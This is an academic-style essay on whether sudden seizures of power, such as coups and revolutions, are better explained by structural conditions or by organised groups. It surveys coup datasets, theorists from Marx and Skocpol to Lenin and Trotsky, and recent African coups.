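# Structural conditions and organised agency in sudden seizures of power

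## What counts as a sudden seizure of power, and what the two sides claim

A sudden seizure of power occurs when people take control of a state's central government outside its legal rules, within hours, days or a few weeks. Military coups are the most familiar form, but insurrections and the first days of some revolutions also count. Scholars divide roughly into two camps. One explains these seizures by conditions that nobody chose, such as an empty treasury, a split among the country's leaders, or a history of earlier coups. The other attributes them to disciplined groups that acted on an opportunity.

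The fall of President Andry Rajoelina of Madagascar in October 2025 fits either account. *Beyond Coup Events* (2026), a paper from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), traces it to chronic poverty, a constitution that politicians had fought over for decades, and courts that the public had stopped trusting. When water and power cuts brought young people into the streets on 25 September, the government had little goodwill left. The other account centres on one army unit. After two weeks of protest, a curfew and the dismissal of the cabinet, the president was still in office. Then, on 11 October, soldiers of CAPSAT, the army's personnel and administrative corps, joined the demonstrators. Rajoelina left the country, CAPSAT announced on 14 October that it was taking control of the state, and three days later Colonel Michael Randrianirina was sworn in as interim president. The two accounts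 do not conflict on any fact, and the UNDP paper contains both.

### Coups and their neighbours

In ordinary speech, "coup" covers almost any abrupt change at the top, and scholars' own lists of coups long varied nearly as much. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), Powell and Thyne compared fourteen earlier sources, which disagreed about who could stage a coup and by what means. They rejected 809 of the 1,259 candidate events they checked, either because they could find no trace of the event or because it was something else, such as a plot or a guerrilla offensive. They define a coup attempt as an "illegal and overt" attempt by soldiers or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting chief executive.

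The definition requires the target to be the chief executive, so when Nepalese police rose against their officers over poor food rations, it was a mutiny, because nobody challenged the prime minister. The people acting must belong to the state, but they can be civilians, like Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, whose 1962 attempt failed because he could not win over the army. Powell and Thyne argue that leaving out such cases would bias the data towards successes, since civilians often begin a coup and the army then decides whether it succeeds. Attempts with foreign support count, such as the 1953 coup in Iran, which the CIA supported, but foreign-led ones do not, such as the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979.

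The attempt must also be illegal. A general who bluntly advises a prime minister to resign, as one did in Thailand in 2008, has not staged a coup. The attempt need not involve bloodshed, but it must include a visible move to take power. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments have reason to invent them as a pretext for repression.

Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The men who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 lasted three days, so their coup counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne concede that a week is somewhat arbitrary. They considered defining success as installing a government of the plotters' own choosing, but rejected that test because it requires knowing what the plotters wanted. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, for instance, the coup leaders barred members of the military from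 standing in the subsequent elections. The seven-day test is much easier to apply, but it gives no information about who governs a year later.

Most coup leaders are soldiers. In *Coup leaders*, a dataset covering 1950 to 2020, Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) found that civilians led only a small number of coups and that high-ranking officers were the largest group of leaders.

A self-coup is an illegal extension of power by a leader who already holds office. Powell and Thyne removed 52 self-coups from their candidate cases because a sitting executive cannot unseat himself. An insurrection is an armed rising against the government by people outside the state seeking power for themselves. When the FMLN guerrillas of El Salvador launched their 1981 offensive, they urged soldiers to defect, but no part of the government joined them, so the episode is not listed as a coup. "Social revolution"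 is the sociologist Theda Skocpol's term for a rapid change of both state and class structure, carried out partly through revolt from below. A coup can change much less. The Center for Systemic Peace, whose definition Pew Research Center quotes, requires a substantial change of leaders and policies but not necessarily of the way the country is ruled.

Real events can fit more than one of these categories. Russia in 1917 had a soldiers' mutiny that helped bring down the tsar, then an insurrection that put the Bolsheviks in office, and a social revolution that spanned both. Events can be hard to classify even with news reports from the day. On 29 August 2026 soldiers in Niamey, Niger's capital, tried to take the presidential palace, the airport and the national television station, according to allAfrica's *Au pays*. The presidential guard and Russian paramilitaries put them down by evening.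 The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) reported a mutiny by disaffected soldiers, whereas allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) described an apparent attempt to seize power. The soldiers' demands were still unknown when the shooting stopped. Powell and Thyne have tentatively recorded it as a coup attempt, and the choice of the palace as a target supports that reading.

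### Conditions, triggers and plotters

Belkin and Schofer (2003), in *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, began by comparing Syria and France. When they wrote, neither country had seen a successful coup for more than thirty years, yet specialists would have agreed that the danger was much greater in Syria. That judgement could not have been based on the recent record.

Belkin and Schofer separated structural conditions from triggers. A structural condition is a slow-changing feature of a state, economy or society that no single actor can alter at will. A trigger is a short-term event that sets off a coup attempt where structural conditions already allow one. They compare structural conditions to high cholesterol, which raises the long-term risk of a heart attack, and triggers to the jog or stressful event that brings one on. Three guidelines help to tell them apart: structural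 causes tend to change slowly, they lie deeper in the political system, and triggers tend not to produce coups without them. The legitimacy of a regime is therefore structural, because it usually takes years to build. An officer's grievance is a trigger, because it can arise overnight and does not lead to a coup in a country that is otherwise secure. Some causes can be both. A civil war, for example, can weaken a state for a decade and also provoke a coup in a particular week. Belkin and Schofer classed five of the 21 causes they collected from earlier research as both.

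Another reason Syria went decades without a coup is that its rulers practised coup-proofing, meaning measures that make coups harder, such as maintaining rival armed forces or promoting loyalists. France had less need of such measures. A country without coups may thus be safe, or it may be dangerous but well guarded, and an observer cannot tell which from a count of past coups. Belkin and Schofer wanted to measure coup risk, the probability that a coup will be attempted in a country over a given period. They did not try to explain which coups succeed.

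Organised agency is the deliberate, coordinated action of a group with leaders, a plan and discipline. It is more than an event, but it is not a slow-changing condition either. Belkin and Schofer's seven pure triggers include officers' grievances, the cohesion and popularity of the military, economic and political crises, and the example of coups in neighbouring countries, but not the quality of the plot. That omission is reasonable in a study of where attempts happen, but a theory of why some attempts work could hardly leave it out.

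### Three senses of "cause"

Much of the quarrel comes from using the word "cause" for different claims. A necessary cause is one the event cannot happen without, as a fire cannot burn without oxygen. A sufficient cause brings the event about whenever it is present, and very little in politics meets that standard. A contributing cause only makes the event more likely. High cholesterol contributes to heart attacks in this sense, since people with low levels do have them and many with high levels never do.

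Belkin and Schofer word their claim more strongly than their comparison supports. They write that triggers cannot lead to a coup without structural causes, which makes structural causes necessary. This is partly true by definition, because one feature that defines a trigger is that it tends to have no effect without structural causes. If a coup happened in an apparently safe country, a defender of the claim could therefore reply that the country must have had hidden weaknesses. Evidence can refute the claim only if scholars name the structural conditions in advance and measure them separately from the coups they are meant to explain.

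Suppose that a seizure of power needs both a weak state and a group able to act together. It then makes no sense to ask which of them caused a particular seizure, because removing either would have prevented it. Across many cases, though, whichever is scarcer explains more of the variation in where seizures occur. If many countries have such groups but few have weak states, state weakness will account for nearly all of that variation, and in the reverse case organisation will.

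### Four questions

The dispute between structure and agency is really about four questions, and the answer to one does not settle the others.

1. Is a seizure of power possible in this country at this time?
2. Does anyone attempt it?
3. Does the attempt succeed?
4. Who ends up in power?

The African crises of late 2025 show that power can be seized in very different ways under similar conditions. UNDP found much the same weaknesses in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, including feeble institutions, disputed constitutions and falling trust in the courts. A seizure was possible in both countries, but the attempts came about differently. Mass protest opened the way in Madagascar, while in Guinea-Bissau senior officers detained the president on 26 November, the day before the announcement of contested election results.

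On 7 December, soldiers in Benin led by Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri briefly took the state broadcaster and declared the president removed, but loyal troops defeated them. UNDP attributes the failure partly to Benin's stronger institutions, which scored well above those of the other two countries. It also reports that Nigeria sent air and ground support at Benin's request. One case is not enough to determine how much trust in the courts and Nigerian aircraft each contributed to the outcome.

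The protesters in Madagascar were mostly young civilians complaining about water and electricity supplies, but the man who became president was a colonel. An account of why the government fell would not have predicted that he would take power.

The two camps often address different questions. Skocpol's claim that a state must break down before a social revolution can occur is mainly about whether a seizure is possible. Lenin's case for a party of disciplined professional revolutionaries mainly concerns whether the seizure succeeds and who rules afterwards. Both could be right, because many groups may be able to take over a bankrupt state with a mutinous army, and the best-organised of them may win.

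The two sides directly disagree when both address whether a seizure of power depends on the particular group that carries it out. A strong structuralist holds that once a state has broken down, somebody will take power, and that which group does so matters little. A strong believer in agency holds that without this particular group the moment would have passed, or even that skilled plotters can overthrow a state that was in no danger of collapse. The structuralist therefore expects that something similar would have happened without the group, perhaps a few months later. The believer in agency expects the outcome to depend on the plotters' skill, even when conditions are the same.

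### How often seizures happen

The separation between attempting and succeeding also gives the simplest way to work out how common coups are. For an average country:

yearly chance of a successful coup = attempts per country-year × share of attempts that succeed

A country-year is one country observed for one year, and there were roughly 12,000 of them between 1950 and 2023. VOA's *By The Numbers* gives Powell and Thyne's world total up to 3 October 2023 as 492 attempts, of which 245 succeeded and 247 failed. Dividing 492 by 12,000 gives 0.041, or about four attempts for every hundred country-years. The share that succeeded is 245 out of 492, or 49.8 per cent. Multiplied together, the two figures come to about 2 per cent a year, or one successful coup in every 49 country-years. (Strictly this is an average number of coups and not a probability, since a country can have two in one year, as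 Burkina Faso did in 2022. At rates this low the difference is slight.)

No later complete total is in general circulation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) still put the figure at "more than 490" in July 2026. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* adds successful coups in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and a failed one in Benin, and another attempt failed in Niger in August 2026. That makes at least 496 attempts and 247 successes, with some 600 country-years added to the period covered. The attempt rate falls slightly to 3.9 per cent, and the yearly chance of a successful coup stays at about 2 per cent. Powell announced substantial revisions in a note on the data page on 29 August 2026, but even thirty extra attempts would raise the attempt rate only to 4.2 per cent.

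Changing the definition affects the count more. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, more than twice as many. But 281 of those are conspiracies, which Powell and Thyne exclude on principle. Of the remaining 880, 472 succeeded, or 54 per cent. The number of recorded attempts depends heavily on the definition, but the finding that about half succeed seems to depend on it much less.

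The rate of attempts has also fallen below its long average. The Hindu, using Powell and Thyne's data, counted 22 attempts worldwide in the 2010s and 14 between 2020 and July 2023. With about 195 countries, that is a rate of 1.1 per cent a year in the 2010s and 2.0 per cent a year since. The recent increase is real, but the rate is still only half the average since 1950.

Countries differ in both how often coups are attempted and how often they succeed. By VOA's count, Sudan has had 18 attempts since 1950, six of them successful, while Burkina Faso has had 10, nine of them successful. Sudan's frequent attempts and Burkina Faso's high success rate evidently have different causes.

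The 49.8 per cent success rate is also subject to a selection effect, because the recorded attempts are not a random sample of plots. Failure can mean prison or death, so plotters who rate their chances poorly have good reason to wait or give up, and their coups never enter the data. The rate covers only attempts that somebody thought worth launching, so it is probably too high an estimate for a plot picked at random from all those that officers have discussed.

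## Structural theories of revolutions and coups

On 2 December 1851 Louis Bonaparte, the elected president of France, overthrew his own republic in a self-coup, five months before his term ran out. Marx, in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), drew a general lesson from it: "Men make their own history, but they do not make it as they please." They act in circumstances that the past has handed down to them. (The title is the revolutionary calendar's date for the coup of 1799 by Bonaparte's uncle, Napoleon.)

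Marx argued that surprise alone could not explain Bonaparte's coup, because it did not show how three swindlers could capture a country of 36 million people. His own explanation starts in February 1848, when the monarchy fell because the National Guard stood by and the army hardly resisted. In June the new republic crushed a workers' rising in Paris, killing more than 3,000 people and deporting 15,000 without trial. The propertied parties had united against the workers under the slogan of property, family, religion and order. Afterwards, whenever one of these parties tried to defend its own interests, the others used the same slogan against it. The ruling group shrank each time, and by the end of 1851 few organised groups remained to defend the republic.

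The circumstances Marx had in mind included ideas as well as classes. He thought Bonaparte's election as president in December 1848 proved that the French could not forget Napoleon. Nearly everyone in the later dispute could accept Marx's sentence, because in it he credits both people and circumstances without saying how much each contributes. Later theorists tried to specify which circumstances matter and how much choice they leave people.

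### Skocpol's mechanism

Around 1970, frustration was a common explanation for revolt. The American political scientist Ted Gurr argued that people rebel when they receive much less than they have come to expect. Lawson (2015), in *Within and Beyond the 'Fourth Generation' of Revolutionary Theory*, recalls that Theda Skocpol replied by asking what society lacks such frustration. Discontent may be necessary for a revolution, but because it exists in nearly every society, it cannot explain why revolutions are rare. Skocpol instead explained revolutions by a rarer condition, the collapse of states.

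Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) covers France from 1789, Russia in 1917 and China between 1911 and 1949. She had already worked out the core of the argument in a 1976 article, *France, Russia, China*. All three countries were what she calls agrarian bureaucracies, farming societies in which a partly bureaucratic state and a landed upper class jointly controlled the peasants. The state needed the landlords' cooperation to collect taxes, and the landlords needed the state's soldiers to collect rents.

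Richer and better organised foreign rivals forced these states to spend more on their armies, and they could raise the money only through reforms that cut into the landlords' privileges. France fought in three general European wars in the eighteenth century and gained almost nothing. After the third, the War of American Independence, the treasury could raise no more loans, so ministers proposed to reform the tax system. The *parlements*, the high courts, blocked the reform. Their judges had bought their offices, and the king could not dismiss them. When the crown tried to override the courts in 1787 and 1788, the upper classes defied it, crowds demonstrated, and army officers were unwilling to use force because they were privileged men themselves and sympathised with the judges. The financial crisis thus led to a general loss of royal authority.

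China took a similar path. Provincial landowners had raised their own armies to put down the great rebellions of the mid-nineteenth century and had taken over much of the tax collection. After 1895, war indemnities, foreign debts and military spending wrecked Beijing's budget. In 1911 the government decided to buy up a railway in Sichuan in which the local gentry had invested heavily. The gentry rebelled, the revolt spread, and military governors and provincial leaders declared one province after another independent.

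Skocpol acknowledges that landed elites blocked the mobilisation of resources in only two of her three cases, the exception being Russia. Russian officials mostly lived on their salaries rather than on land, and they carried through major reforms, including the emancipation of the serfs in 1861. The First World War broke the state anyway. Her theory therefore allows a state to break down under moderate foreign pressure if landlords obstruct it, or under overwhelming pressure whether or not they do. This makes the theory more accurate but also harder to refute, because it is easy to call the pressure overwhelming once a state has fallen.

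State breakdown alone might lead only to a quarrel among the elite. For a social revolution, peasants must also revolt, and Skocpol argues that their ability to do so depends less on how poor they are than on how closely landlords supervise them. French peasants owned about a third of the land, and their villages managed the commons and shared out the taxes. The troops who protected the landlords answered to royal officials, so the landlords lost this protection as soon as the royal administration stopped working. Russian peasants likewise had their communes. In the 1917 disturbances that Skocpol cites, peasants targeted landlords 4,954 times, but richer peasants, the government and the clergy only 770 times combined.

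Chinese peasants had no such independence, because the gentry ran the local militias and poor relief. After 1927 the Nationalists drove their Communist rivals out of the cities, and for a decade the Communists survived much as earlier rebels had, in mountainous border areas and often in alliance with bandits. They could organise villages against the gentry only after they had secured a territory in the north-west, from 1937. Skocpol thinks they chiefly gave the peasants protection, since the grievances were already there. She calls China "the exception that proves the rule" about peasant autonomy. Disciplined organisation also contributed most in China, and she says that the closing stages of the Chinese revolution look more like a movement of leaders and followers than the other two revolutions do.

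The last step is building a new state. The radicals were mostly educated people who sought careers in public life but could not reach the top, such as provincial lawyers in France and students in Russia and China. To win, a group had to accept the peasants' seizure of land, which ruled out anyone with close ties to the landowners. The winners then faced war and disorder, and responded by building states more centralised than the ones they had replaced. Skocpol's mechanism limits which groups could win, but it does not explain why the Bolsheviks ended up ruling alone, since the Left Socialist Revolutionaries, a party with peasant support, were also willing to accept the land seizures in 1917.

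### Why revolutions "come"

The best-known line in Skocpol's book, as quoted in Lawson's *Happy Anniversary?* (2019), is "revolutions are not made, they come", which she took from the American abolitionist Wendell Phillips. She adopted it because the people whose actions led to these revolutions mostly wanted something else. The French judges called for the Estates General, an assembly that had not met since 1614, to protect privileges that the revolution soon abolished. Rioting peasants wanted cheaper bread and their customary rights, and the Sichuan gentry wanted to keep control of their railway. The radicals who wanted a new society were too few to bring down the old one. If no group's plan matches the outcome, studying those plans will not explain it.

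This is a good argument against treating revolutions as the work of conspirators, but it does not show that choices made no difference. A revolution can depend on the decisions of people who did not intend one. If the French judges had accepted new taxes in 1787, for example, the crown might have avoided bankruptcy. Skocpol would answer that the judges' wealth and position made them very likely to refuse. That is plausible, but saying that they were very likely to refuse is weaker than saying of revolutions that "they come".

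Skocpol's theory predicts a social revolution only where the administration and army have broken down and peasants can organise beyond their landlords' reach. A social revolution against a working state, or one without a peasant revolt, would count against it. Iran's 1979 revolution was an early difficulty because it was urban and did not follow a lost war. Lawson adds Germany in 1919 and 1923, where no revolution succeeded despite conditions he considers favourable. That example is weaker because Germany was by then an industrial country, unlike the societies Skocpol had described. Lawson also points out that she limited the theory to her three cases and later suggested that parts of it apply more widely. Evidence from other countries cannot refute the narrow version, since it makes no claims about them.

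Skocpol leaves a role for leaders, but only after the state has collapsed and the peasants have risen. Organised radicals can then have a great effect on a society, she writes, though not always the one they planned. Her theory therefore deals partly with who ends up ruling, as well as with whether a seizure of power is possible. Because it deals with change over years or decades, it can explain why the Russian state was too weak to defend itself in 1917, but not why the Bolsheviks took power in one particular week.

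### Goldstone's three pressures

The sociologist Jack Goldstone, in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), put population growth where Skocpol had put foreign competition. When a population grows faster than the economy, prices rise and taxes fixed in money lose their value, so the state runs short. Elite families have more sons than there are posts for them. Wages fall, towns fill up, and young people make up a larger share of the population, which makes crowds easier to raise. Goldstone combined the three pressures in one index:

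political stress = state fiscal distress × competition within the elite × readiness of the population to mobilise

He multiplied the terms because he thought each pressure is dangerous mainly in the presence of the others. A bankrupt government can usually recover if the elite stays united behind it, and a hungry crowd achieves little against a solvent government with a loyal army. If each pressure is scored from 1 to 10, a country with an empty treasury but a united elite and a quiet population might score 10, 1 and 1, while one with moderate trouble of every kind might score 4, 4 and 4. The scores add up to 12 in both countries, but their product is 10 in the first and 64 in the second. Multiplication also lets stress rise quickly, since doubling all three pressures makes it eight times as high.

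The formula expresses a hypothesis about how the pressures interact, and that hypothesis needs separate evidence. The result also depends on how scholars score the terms, and those who already know when the state collapsed may be tempted to choose scores that fit. If the scores are fixed in advance, the model could be refuted by a state that broke down while one of the three pressures was very low, or by an index that stayed high for generations without a breakdown. The model cannot predict the month of a crisis or which group will take advantage of it.

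Goldstone gives leaders and ideas a larger role once the state is failing. Lawson notes that Goldstone's 1991 book already allowed for ideology and political culture both in mobilising opposition and in holding a regime together. By 2014 Goldstone listed five conditions: fiscal strain, alienated elites, popular anger, shared stories of resistance, and favourable international relations, such as a foreign patron withdrawing support from the regime. He described them as necessary and sufficient for the kind of instability that leads to revolutionary situations. This is a bold claim, since a single country with all five conditions and no such instability would refute it. With the addition of shared stories, his conditions are also no longer purely material.

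### Huntington and Finer on coups

A coup needs no peasant rising and no bankrupt treasury, so theories of revolution explain it poorly. Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist, offered a different account in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968). Schools, newspapers and city life raise people's expectations faster than a poor economy can meet them. Those who see no way to get ahead privately turn to politics. Whether this is dangerous depends on the strength of the parties, legislatures and other bodies that have to absorb them, which Huntington expressed as a ratio:

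political instability = political participation ÷ political institutionalisation

Where institutions are weak, each group uses whatever means it has. Students riot, workers strike, and soldiers stage coups. Huntington called such a society "praetorian", after the guards who installed and deposed Roman emperors. He argued that the causes of coups lie mainly in politics and not in the army, and that the army's role changes with the level of political participation. Officers tend to be reformers when they overthrow a narrow oligarchy and conservatives when the mass of the population is about to enter politics.

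Huntington's theory predicts that coups will be most common where political participation has outgrown institutions, not simply where people are poorest. Madagascar in 2025, with its mass protests and distrusted courts, fits fairly well. Guinea-Bissau fits less well because its officers acted without pressure from mass protests. The theory would be wrong if coups were just as frequent in countries with strong institutions. As with Belkin and Schofer's structural causes, testing this requires a measure of institutions that does not depend on the coups themselves. Huntington's own criteria, which include an organisation's age, complexity and independence, meet that requirement but are hard to apply. In his account, leaders can slowly build institutions, but the skill of plotters hardly matters because a praetorian society always has another group of officers who could attempt a coup.

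In *The Man on Horseback* (1962), the British political scientist Samuel Finer asked why armies do not rule everywhere, given that they are better organised than any civilian body and hold most of the weapons. He answered that soldiers cannot run a complex society alone and have no accepted right to govern. They intervene, he argued, when they have both a motive and an opportunity. The motive may be the national interest as they see it, the interests of a class or region, the army's own interests, or personal ambition. The opportunity comes when a government depends heavily on its soldiers or faces a crisis it cannot manage.

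How far the officers can go depends on what Finer called political culture, meaning how widely people accept the rules for transferring power and how well they are organised in parties, unions and other associations. Where acceptance is strong, the army can only advise or apply pressure, as the Thai general did in 2008. Where it is weaker, soldiers can replace one civilian government with another, and where it is weakest they can rule in their own name. Lasting military rule in a country whose citizens were strongly attached to civilian government would be evidence against Finer's theory, but a brief coup would not, because he expected coups there to fail for lack of public support.

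Finer gives individuals a larger role than Skocpol or Huntington does. Political culture is a structural condition, but motives belong to particular officers, and two countries with the same political culture can have very different armies. His theory is therefore useful for explaining whether anyone attempts a coup, but it is also harder to test, because officers rarely announce their motives beforehand and nearly always claim afterwards to have acted for the nation.

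### Sewell's objection and Skocpol's reply

The historian William Sewell admired Skocpol's book as a model of comparative history, but in *Ideologies and social revolutions* (1994) he called her treatment of ideology inadequate. Quinn's *First Responses* quotes his view that her rejection of ideology was an "extreme position". Skocpol had asked whether revolutionaries followed an ideological plan, found that events kept overturning their plans, and concluded that ideology explained little. Sewell thought this was the wrong test. He saw an ideology mainly as a set of shared assumptions that nobody in particular owns and that shapes how a whole society is organised, rather than as a programme that somebody writes.

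On the night of 4 August 1789, while peasants were attacking manor houses, the French National Assembly gave up the landlords' feudal rights. Skocpol's mechanism explains this well. But the deputies also abolished the special privileges of provinces and towns and the sale of judicial offices, which the rioting peasants had not been attacking. A belief that all citizens should live under the same law explains these further reforms better than fear of the peasants does.

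In her rejoinder, *Cultural idioms and political ideologies in the revolutionary reconstruction of state power*, Skocpol (1994) conceded that she had dealt with the subject too briefly and had treated ideologies only as deliberate blueprints. She agreed that culture is larger than any individual but did not accept Sewell's alternative, which she thought too anonymous. She preferred to separate the broad cultural idioms available to everyone from the ideologies that identifiable groups put together and use in political struggles.

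In this exchange, Skocpol gave more weight to agency than Sewell did. Sewell presented his view of ideology as compatible with her structural analysis, and he treated ideas as one more structure that nobody chose. Skocpol's reply brought particular groups, and what they do with ideas, back into the explanation. The exchange established that her 1979 account was incomplete, especially on what revolutionaries do with power once they have it. It did not address her explanation of why the old states collapsed, and it did not settle how much ideas can change when material conditions stay the same, which remains an open question. Saab (2023), in *Ideology and the Revolutionary Process*, argues that theories of revolution have yet to integrate ideology convincingly.

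### Lawson on structure and agency

George Lawson, a scholar of international relations, objects to the debate's separation of structure from agency, arguing that it hides how each forms the other and that no action takes place outside a structure. He also finds that structural histories become much less structural when they narrate events, as with the Bolsheviks' developed strategy for revolution and the Chinese Communists' decades of campaigning. This second objection is only partly fair to Skocpol, who always said that organised radicals could matter after a breakdown. The objection is stronger for China, where the party's long campaign helped create the conditions for the peasant revolt.

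Lawson's best illustration is France. In 1792 the Girondins, a leading revolutionary faction, pressed for war abroad. When the campaigns went badly, their rivals the Jacobins accused them of betraying the revolution, and the war opened the way for the Terror. Skocpol treats war as an external pressure that weakens a state, but in France a faction helped bring the war about, and a year later the war was a condition that no single actor could change at will.

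Lawson is right that, over several years, today's structure is partly the result of earlier choices. The distinction between structure and agency is much easier to defend over a few days or weeks. Officers planning a coup for next week cannot change how far the public trusts the courts or whether the treasury can pay the troops, whoever was responsible for those conditions. Separating structure from agency therefore requires choosing a date and counting as structural whatever the people involved could not have changed by then.

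Scholars disagree on whether newer theories escape the problem. Beck and Ritter report that one critic, Allinson, sees the latest generation of theory as a return to agency, while Lawson thinks it keeps the old division between structure and agency. Lawson would study revolutions through the relations between groups and across borders, and look for causal "configurations" that recur in different revolutions rather than a fixed list of causes. Progress in Political Economy's *Configurations vs Causes*, a reply to his book, welcomes the attention to relations but finds his treatment of causation "trickier". The difficulty is that if a configuration recurs reliably, it amounts to a prediction, and Lawson would have to say in advance, as Skocpol did, which cases would prove it wrong.

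## Theories of the disciplined party and the small group of plotters

Skocpol gave organised radicals a role only after the old state had collapsed. The opposing view, that organisation decides whether power changes hands, comes largely from revolutionaries. They wrote to win arguments with rivals about what to do next, so readers have to separate their claims about causes from their calls to action.

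### Blanqui's secret societies

Auguste Blanqui (1805–1881), a French communist who spent more than half his adult life in prison, gave his name to Blanquism, the doctrine that a small conspiratorial group must start the socialist revolution. According to the International Institute of Social History, he and two associates organised the Society of Families in 1834 and, after its discovery, the Society of the Seasons. Blanqui's rules for the earlier society, *Organization of the Society of Families*, divided members into groups of five, each under a chief whom the centre appointed. The secrecy was partly a response to the state. *The will to act*, an essay on Blanqui in the journal *Links*, points out that open agitation invited repression.

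On 12 May 1839 the Society of the Seasons attempted a rising in Paris. In an account included in *Critical assessments*, a collection of writings on Blanqui, Friedrich Engels later wrote that the police had never infiltrated the conspiracy and that the rising took the authorities by surprise. Even so, few Parisians joined, and the authorities promptly crushed it. This is strong evidence that organisation alone is not enough, but the test is imperfect because, by Engels's account, the society's discipline had already failed. Its members had grown tired of waiting and left their leaders to choose between acting and watching the society fall apart.

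Engels was not a neutral witness, since he and Marx had joined the League of the Just, a secret society of German artisans, on condition that it scrap its old conspiratorial forms, as Monty Johnstone recounts. Engels also argued that if a small minority makes the revolution, a dictatorship of that minority must follow. This objection is about who ends up in power, so it would apply even if the rising had succeeded.

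Blanqui sometimes argued against the kind of seizure of power associated with his name. In his *Speech at the Prado*, given in Paris just after the monarchy fell in February 1848, he urged several hundred revolutionaries to wait until the mass of the people was ready to rise. He warned that if they seized power "like thieves in the night", other ambitious men might soon remove them by similar means. He had noticed what political scientists now call the coup trap, in which a past coup raises the chance of another.

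### Lenin's professional revolutionaries

In *What Is To Be Done?* (1902), Lenin started from a practical failure. During the 1890s, Russian students had formed Marxist circles, made contact with workers and printed leaflets, but the police had arrested them. One observer Lenin quotes estimated that a young agitator could work for four to six months before the arrests came. The police often knew the leaders from their student days and left a few free on purpose, so that they would recruit more people to arrest. When a circle's members were arrested, their experience was lost. Meanwhile, strikes were spreading, so the workers' movement was growing faster than the organisations that hoped to lead it.

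Lenin proposed a small, secret organisation of professional revolutionaries, whether they had begun as students or as factory workers. He wanted trade unions to stay separate and to be as large and open as the law allowed. A rival journal had objected that the police could remove a dozen wise men more easily than a hundred fools. Lenin replied that trained people are harder to catch, and that a mass movement cannot last without a stable group of leaders who pass on its experience. He argued that a movement needs such a group more as more people join it spontaneously. He also argued that if professionals secretly handled the riskiest work, more people could help with tasks such as distributing an illegal newspaper, because those tasks would become less dangerous.

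Lenin gave organised agency a large role in *What Is to Be Done?*, writing "Give us an organisation of revolutionaries, and we will overturn Russia", but he also said that only the mass of workers can determine the outcome of the movement. He tied the case for a small, secret membership to autocracy, and admired the German Social Democrats, who had a mass party and kept the same few experienced leaders for decades. On this view, the political system determines which kind of organisation can survive.

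Lenin could show that amateurs failed, but not that professionals did better, because Russia had few of them to compare. The closest precedent was the People's Will, a conspiratorial group that included some of the leaders he admired. It killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881, and the police largely destroyed it within a few years. Tony Cliff, a British Marxist sympathetic to Lenin, later judged that the pamphlet mechanically overemphasised organisation, but thought this useful at a time when workers already wanted to confront their employers and needed political direction. The better-known dispute, which James O'Toole describes, is over whether Lenin wanted intellectuals to rule the workers. That question is separate from whether he was right about what kind of organisation survives a police raid.

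The American sociologist Philip Selznick explained more fully why discipline produces power in *The Organizational Weapon* (1952), a study of Communist parties for the RAND Corporation. An ordinary association gets a few hours a month from members who also have families, jobs and other loyalties. The Communist "combat party" sought total commitment. It weakened members' outside ties and trained them to accept any assignment, so its leaders could deploy them without having to persuade them. Suppose only 300 of a union's 10,000 members usually attend meetings. Another 301 members who always attend and vote as instructed can control its decisions, although they make up only about 3 per cent of the membership.

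The example also shows that this power depends on other members staying away. If 2,000 ordinary members started coming to meetings, the same 301 would lose every contested vote. Selznick recognised this and thought that institutions that keep their members' loyalty are hard to capture. However, he relied heavily on the Communists' own manuals and directives, which are better evidence of how the party wanted its members to behave than of how they actually behaved.

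### Three conditions for a rising

By September 1917 Lenin had his organisation and had to decide when to use it. In *Marxism and Insurrection*, a letter to his party's Central Committee first published in 1921, he set three conditions for a rising. It must rely on the most advanced class, not on a conspiracy or a party. The people must be in a revolutionary upsurge. The moment must be a turning point, when the active part of the population is most active and both the enemy and the revolution's half-hearted friends are wavering most. He thought the plotters' skill became decisive only when all three conditions held, and that neglecting it then would betray the revolution.

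Lenin supported this by comparing July and September 1917. In July, the Bolsheviks' followers had at times controlled Petrograd, then the Russian capital. He argued that taking power would still have been a mistake, because the army and the provinces would have marched on the city and his own supporters were not yet willing to die to hold it. By September, the party had majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets, the elected councils of workers and soldiers. The persecution of the Bolsheviks after July and then a failed revolt by General Lavr Kornilov had changed opinion.

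Because the party and the city were the same on both dates, the comparison isolates the effect of conditions better than most, though imperfectly, because the party was also larger and better armed by September. Lenin was also trying to persuade reluctant colleagues and told them that victory was assured, so he had a strong motive to find all three conditions in place.

These conditions do not fit neatly into Belkin and Schofer's scheme. They changed within ten weeks, too quickly to be structural, but they were broader and lasted longer than a trigger. The party also had some control over them, because it had campaigned for its majorities in the soviets. Lenin could fairly claim to differ from Blanqui in wanting mass support first. But Ian Birchall, reviewing Doug Greene's *Communist Insurgent* (2017), notes that writers often quote Lenin's phrase "we are not Blanquists" out of context, when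 he was calling for a revolutionary government that expressed the will of most workers and peasants.

### Trotsky on the missing party

Leon Trotsky, who had helped lead the October rising, argued in *The Lessons of October* (1924) that workers cannot take power without a party, whereas property owners can. In his view, property owners have money, education and connections among officials, so they can take over after a revolution that other people made. Workers need a party to make up for their lack of these advantages. Trotsky pointed to Germany in November 1918, where a spontaneous rising overthrew the old government but the middle class ended up in power.

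This argument is mainly about who rules after a government falls, but it also helps explain why military plotters rarely need a party. Officers already have weapons, subordinates and a chain of command, which is much of what Lenin's followers spent years building.

Trotsky thought that Germany in 1923 had met every condition for revolution except resolute party leadership. In *The Art of Insurrection*, a chapter of his history of the Russian Revolution, he wrote that the party had also been the weakest link in a list of defeats from the Paris Commune of 1871 to Spain in 1931. If he was right that suitable conditions were common but capable parties were rare, the quality of the party would explain most of the difference between success and failure.

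Trotsky decided which situations had been suitable after he knew how they ended, as a scholar does who scores Goldstone's three pressures with hindsight. He could therefore always count a defeat as a failure of leadership. A structuralist can reply to him, as to Lawson, that conditions in Germany in 1923 were not favourable enough, since the army still obeyed its commanders.

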